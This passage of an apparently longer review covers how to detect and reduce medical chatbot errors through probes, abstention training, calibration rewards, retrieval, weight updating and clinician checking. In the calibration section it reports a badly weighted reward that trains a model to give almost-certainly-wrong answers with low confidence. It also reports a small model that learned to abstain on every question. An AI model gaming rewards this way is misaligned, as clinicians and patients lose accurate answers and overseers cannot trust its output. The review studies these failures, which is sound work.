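Internal detectors often find information that the answer doesn't show. In OpenHalDet, the best probes did better than comparing repeated answers, and internal signals were the most useful kind of uncertainty signal for the persistent errors Kim studied. Internal detectors are also fast and can cover questions for which nobody has a suitable document. They might transfer better with more varied medical training data. Nobody appears to have tested a probe trained on a large collection of stable medical errors.

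Detectors that examine only the model cannot catch some errors, most clearly when advice has changed. Suppose a model recommended drug A the day before the guideline changed and gives the same answer the day after. The answer has gone from right to wrong, but the weights, the question and therefore the activations are the same, so no such detector can classify the first answer as right and the second as wrong. The probe for stale facts built by Elbadry and colleagues could at best warn that this is the kind of fact that changes, and only the new guideline can show that it has changed.

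A probe also learns what counts as true from labels that people give its training data. If the labelers used the old guideline, the probe would learn to treat drug B as the error. Internal detection therefore depends on outside sources too, but only during training, whereas claim-by-claim checking uses them for every answer.

The evidence is more mixed for stable errors that don't involve a change in the facts. Internal signals can identify some of these errors, but there is little reason to expect the signals to catch one built on a strong, familiar association. An outside source can in principle settle such a case, but the guideline checker missed about half of the false claims in new sets of questions, so passing its check is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

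Combining both kinds of detector seems better than using one, but the method matters. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their probe's score with that of a separate detector trained to mark unsupported passages. This raised the ranking score to 0.924, from 0.894 for the probe alone and 0.864 for the other detector alone. They also tried to save time by using the probe only when the other detector was uncertain, but this worked less well than averaging. A similar shortcut would be risky in a hospital, because checking guidelines only when a chatbot seems unsure would skip the answers it repeats with confidence.

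## Which remedies reduce errors, and at what cost

Flagging a doubtful answer doesn't correct it. To reduce errors, developers can train a model to abstain or to report its confidence accurately, give it current documents, or retrain it on new guidelines. Clinicians can also check its answers. Each remedy reduces only some kinds of error, and these remedies lose some correct answers, take time or need upkeep.

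### Training a model to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the above-average answers more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else −1, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong dose, so the model gains nothing by abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) scores an abstention as 0 instead. Abstention soon fell almost to zero during training with the two-level reward, but stayed at a meaningful level with the three-level reward.

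Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models this way on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They scored right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, and varied the reward r for abstaining. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected score when c is below (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

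| Training | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but "I don't know" offered | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| r = −0.5 | 25% confidence | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| r = −0.25 | 37.5% confidence | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| r = 0 | 50% confidence | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| r = 0.3 | 65% confidence | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The highest reward cut both wrong and correct answers by 17 percentage points. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, the untrained and trained models have the same net score, about 38. If it subtracts three times as much, the untrained model scores −16.5 and the trained one 17.1. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be several points off.

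The smaller model, Granite 2B, abstained on every question when the reward for abstaining was highest. This was the best policy for a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training, so without that ability its chance of being right on any question was well below the 65% needed for answering to yield more reward than abstaining. On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never abstained at first, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it didn't learn to abstain until the researchers gave it examples.

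Any model can make fewer errors by answering less, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of answers fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, did this and separated two ways in which training can help:

errors left = original errors − net corrections − errors withheld

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it abstains on 30, of which 24 would have been wrong, and on the other 70 it corrects five more errors than it introduces. That leaves 11 errors in 70 answers, or about 16%. Of the 29 errors removed, 24 reflect the model's judgment about when to abstain and five reflect an improved ability to answer.

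Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with TruthRL's reward with the original models, whose answers were withheld or given according to their semantic entropy. The two methods were about equally good at choosing what to withhold. The original models had got wrong about 84% of the questions TruthRL abstained on and about 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers.

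The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a separate probe to decide when they should abstain. At the same answer rate, the share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other kinds of abstention training. The lead over TruthRL is small, and the probe did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, none of them on medical questions.

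The larger advantage of a separate probe is that a hospital could set a strict threshold for drug doses and a looser one for general questions without retraining the model. In Zhang's experiments, changing the reward for abstaining barely changed how often TruthRL's models answered, whereas Jha's smaller model went from never abstaining to always abstaining over a fairly narrow range of rewards. Neither behaviour would let a hospital choose how often the model abstains.

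Chatbots that search also give fewer correct answers when they abstain more. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents on mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions. When the unanswerable share rose from 10% to 20%, refusals rose from 6% to 29% of all questions and correct answers fell from 48% to 43%. Among the questions the agents did answer, the share they got right rose from 51% to 58%, which is still far too low for clinical use.

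The training method can reduce a model's performance more than the refusals do. Yang and colleagues taught models which problems they could solve. Models that learned by imitating the right decisions, without any reasoning, kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, whereas reinforcement learning preserved practically all of it.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

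A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is, which leaves the decision to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewarded both:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. A right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01.

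Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right that drug B is the first-line treatment. Its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%, so overstating its confidence lowers the reward. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the expected reward is the square of that chance, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

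Damani and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six sets of questions unlike the training data, calibration error was 0.21, against 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 in the base model. The benefit carried over to these questions, but the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

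A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping a reader pick out the errors. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani's model did better, but it assigned a random correct answer more confidence than a random wrong one only about 69% of the time.

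A badly balanced reward can even train a model to choose answers that are almost certainly wrong, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of the Brier term, and the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Its best answer, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.3 − (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) = −0.12. An answer that is almost certainly wrong, given with almost no confidence, earns more, about 0. Tan and colleagues observed this behaviour on ordinary datasets and proved which rewards prevent it. Damani's reward does, because it gives correctness and the Brier term equal weight.

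Their proof also shows that a reward like Damani's is equivalent to grading each answer under OpenAI's proposed error penalties at every possible confidence threshold and taking a weighted total. The weights can be chosen to penalise slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, which would suit medicine. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends Damani's method by also using the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning.

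None of these experiments tested calibration after the facts had changed, when a model's confidence in drug A would stay as high as before.

### Retrieval and where it fails

Retrieval can supply the new guideline. A typical system splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the clinician's question in the same way, then adds the few passages with the most similar numbers to the prompt. But the search may miss the right passage, and the collection may contain only the old guideline or both versions. Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model can leave out the lower dose for patients with failing kidneys.

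*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* used a benchmark called DriftMedQA to measure the effect of retrieval. The researchers took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. A language model turned these into 4,290 patient scenarios. Seven models from 2024 had to endorse or reject the recommendation in each scenario.

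Without retrieval, GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the outdated ones, so much of its success with current advice may reflect a tendency to agree. The researchers also calculated a conflict ratio, the share of pairs in which a model endorsed both versions out of those in which it endorsed at least one.

Adding the current recommendations to the prompt lowered the ratio for most models but raised it from 34% to 40% for Ministral 8B and from 45% to 70% for Llama 3 8B. The system found the right recommendation 92% of the time, so failed searches are unlikely to explain these increases. The researchers suggest that retrieved text can make a model more likely to endorse flawed advice when the two versions differ subtly.

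They also tried preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and adjusts its weights to make the better one in each pair more likely. For Llama 3, preference training alone lowered the conflict ratio only to 43%, but combining it with retrieval lowered the ratio to 26%. For Ministral, the combination lowered it to 10%.

These gains may not carry over to a new guideline. The preference training continued until the models got all 195 pairs right, and the scenarios then tested the same recommendations. The combined method therefore worked on advice the models had already memorised. The researchers also made up the outdated versions, so the test measures whether a model detects a contradiction more than whether it retains old knowledge.

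Retrieval did better on a narrower task, in which a model checked outpatient prescriptions for problems. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports hallucinations in 42 of 213 reviews (19.7%) when the model had no information from the drugs' package inserts and in 10 (4.7%) when it did. The inserts removed the hallucinations from 33 reviews and introduced one in another. Eight of the ten errors made with the inserts concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts. The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because the study counted interactions that the package insert did not mention as hallucinations.

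### Checking the answer on the web

A system can also search after the model has drafted an answer and check the draft against the results. Boulanger (2026) reports in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* that this cut hallucinations from about 10% to about 3% in MedROAD V2, an electronic medical record with a built-in AI assistant. Fabricated citations fell by 85% to 95%, outdated information by 60% to 70%, and dosing errors by 50% to 60%. Answers took three to five times as long.

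The order of these reductions is plausible, because a search can show directly that a paper doesn't exist, but checking a dose also means applying the source to the patient. The figures are weak evidence. Boulanger, who developed the system, repeats them without explaining how the two rates were measured. In the only clinical evaluation described, two doctors assessed 50 cases. If the rates came from those cases, the number with a hallucination would have fallen from five to one or two.

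MedROAD V3, the next version, uses the model only to summarise a patient's risk score and doesn't search the web. Boulanger warns against assuming that V3 shares the 3% rate. V3 has a different check, which rejects a summary if too many of its numbers don't match the data the model received. This can catch an invented laboratory result, but not an unsafe conclusion drawn from correctly quoted numbers.

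### Systems restricted to approved sources

Some medical systems let the model search only a list of approved guidelines and journals. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* calls this whitelisting and argues that it improves answers and makes their sources easier to trace. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out that the system can also decline to answer when the approved sources contain no evidence. This reason to abstain doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

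According to Heydari and Alavi, a urology system with retrieval correctly identified an invented disease, "Aadhises", as not real and declined to answer. Its answers were better than those of the model without retrieval in 88.5% of cases, and an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieval did better than a 70-billion-parameter model without it. The test had only 150 questions, and both models date from 2024.

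The earlier comparison of cancer chatbots also found far fewer false statements with a curated cancer service than with Google results. But curated sources cover less and need constant upkeep. A system restricted to approved guidelines can't answer a question they don't address, and it will confidently recommend drug A if nobody has replaced the old guideline on the list.

### Updating the weights

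Developers can instead teach the model the new advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, by researchers at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, tests how best to present it. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether current recommendations from American cancer guidelines were correct. When the model rejected one, they asked what it would recommend and built training questions around the difference between its answer and the guideline.

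They wrote these questions in four formats. The most successful was the extended matching question, in which several patient descriptions share one list of possible answers. To match each patient to the right answer, the model has to distinguish between similar recommendations, such as treatments for neighbouring stages of a cancer.

The researchers then tested whether the models could determine how far a cancer had advanced in 1,992 cases. They also used HealthBench Professional to check whether training had damaged the models' broader clinical performance.

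| Version of Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging, correct | HealthBench Professional (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Trained on extended matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Trained on the other three formats | 61.5% to 62.7% | 0.237 to 0.253 |
| Two retrieval methods | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Two knowledge-editing methods | 57.9% and 63.8% | 0.087 and 0.099 |

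Knowledge editing is meant to change individual facts without affecting the rest of the model, but both editing methods cut the broader clinical score by more than half. Retrieval also lowered the score, perhaps because the added passages interfered with such a small model's performance on tasks they didn't help with. These results don't show that retrieval would harm a large model's performance.

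Training brought this small model close to Claude Opus 4.6, which got 67.3% of the staging questions right without any special training. But the small model still got more than a third of them wrong. A developer would also have to repeat the training after each revision of the guidelines, whereas retrieval would only require adding the new document.

The study also shows how an outdated test can make an updated model look worse. Training on extended matching questions lowered the model's score on a set of lung cancer questions from 32.7% to 23.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to an answer key based on guidelines that have since changed, so a model that has learned the current advice loses marks. Some of the drop could also be real forgetting, but that is less likely because the score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on a set of liver cancer questions for which the guideline had not changed.

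### Human checking

Almost every proposal for using chatbots in medicine has a person check the answer. Davis, Wegman and colleagues write in *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* that verification may be the only way to prevent hallucinations in routine clinical use. Human oversight is also among the remedies most often recommended in the 21 sources Heydari and Alavi reviewed. But 16 of them were reviews, conceptual papers or opinions, and none of the five empirical studies set out to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

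In related tasks, people asking GPT-4 their own questions checked only about 10% of the answers that had citations, and expert reviewers at leading AI conferences let invented references through. Clinicians have more at stake and may well do better. In a survey that Heydari and Alavi describe, 91.8% of physicians had come across AI hallucinations, so doctors do notice some errors, but the survey doesn't show how many they miss.

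Careful checking can also use up the time the chatbot was meant to save. In a pilot of AI-drafted reports on chronic disease, doctors had to verify everything because they were professionally responsible for it, even though the AI was highly accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) calls this an accountability paradox and argues for ways to check selectively without giving up responsibility.

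Checking becomes more tedious as models improve, because the same amount of checking finds fewer errors. In the prescription study, someone checking every review would have found a hallucination in about one review in five without the package inserts and one in 21 with them. A checker who finds nothing wrong in 20 reviews in a row may pay less attention to the next one.

Warnings could direct attention to the riskiest answers, but clinicians may ignore them if they appear too often. Studies cited by Boulanger found that doctors override between about half and 96% of conventional medication safety alerts. Many of those overrides may be justified, but doctors complied more when the software interrupted them only for the most serious drug interactions. This suggests that a chatbot should reserve prominent warnings for a small number of answers.

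Displayed confidence could work in a similar way, but only if low numbers are rare and wrong answers usually get them. It could also make readers trust confident errors more. Random citations raised trust in GPT-4's answers, and a precise-looking "95%" might do the same. Researchers would need to measure how often displayed confidence leads clinicians to reject wrong answers and how often it leads them to reject right ones.

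### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Errors it mostly misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain | Invented facts and references about which the model is unsure | Superseded advice; errors from familiar associations | Lost correct answers |
| Rewarding accurate confidence | The same errors, if the reader acts on the stated confidence | The same errors, which may carry high confidence | Extra training; the reader must decide what to check |
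| Retrieval | Superseded advice; gaps in knowledge; many invented references | Ignored patient details; errors in the documents | Keeping the collection current; some delay |
| Web check of a finished answer | Invented references most, then outdated advice, then wrong doses | Missing advice; misapplied sources | Three to five times the delay in MedROAD V2 |
| Updating the weights | Superseded advice included in the new training | Anything that changes later | Repeated training; possible loss of other abilities |
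| Human checking | In principle, any error, including an ignored patient detail | Errors that look plausible to a hurried reader | Clinicians' time |

Remedies can also be combined, and DriftMedQA's best results came from using retrieval with preference training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends layers of safeguards and describes the realistic goal as lowering risk, not eliminating hallucinations. Layers add less protection when they share a weakness. For example, if a model is confident in drug A and the search returns the old guideline that recommends it, the search won't correct the error.

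### Better calibration or more outside checking

Researchers disagree about whether medicine should prioritize models that can estimate how likely their answers are to be wrong or systems that check answers against outside sources.

Damani and colleagues argue that models used in healthcare must communicate uncertainty as well as answer accurately. Calibration covers every question, including those that no guideline addresses. It also makes human checking more practical, because clinicians who can safely accept the chatbot's most confident answers have time to look closely at the rest. If they can't trust its confidence, they have to check everything, as the doctors did in the chronic disease pilot.

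The argument for checking answers against outside sources is that the most dangerous answers may be the most confident ones, and that only an outside source can show that advice has changed. A source also gives the clinician something to inspect, while a stated confidence of 80% doesn't show what might be wrong. But outside checks can miss many errors, as the guideline checker built by Vladika's team did.

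Zhang's results weaken one argument for training the model to abstain, since semantic entropy was about as good at choosing which answers to withhold. The broader dispute remains unsettled because semantic entropy and the probe both rely on the model alone, so neither would detect a change in the facts.

Whether to prioritise looking up sources or improving the model's confidence estimates probably depends on the question. For a current treatment, a standard dose or a reference, an authoritative source usually exists, so a system should consult it however confident the model is. For a difficult diagnosis, there may be nothing to look up, and the clinician needs the model's confidence estimate more. Calibration has been poor for such diagnoses, as Jiang's team found with ultra-rare diseases.

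Neither approach does much about missing advice, the main source of potentially severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. Asking for a complete answer helped the general models in that benchmark, but not the clinical tools.
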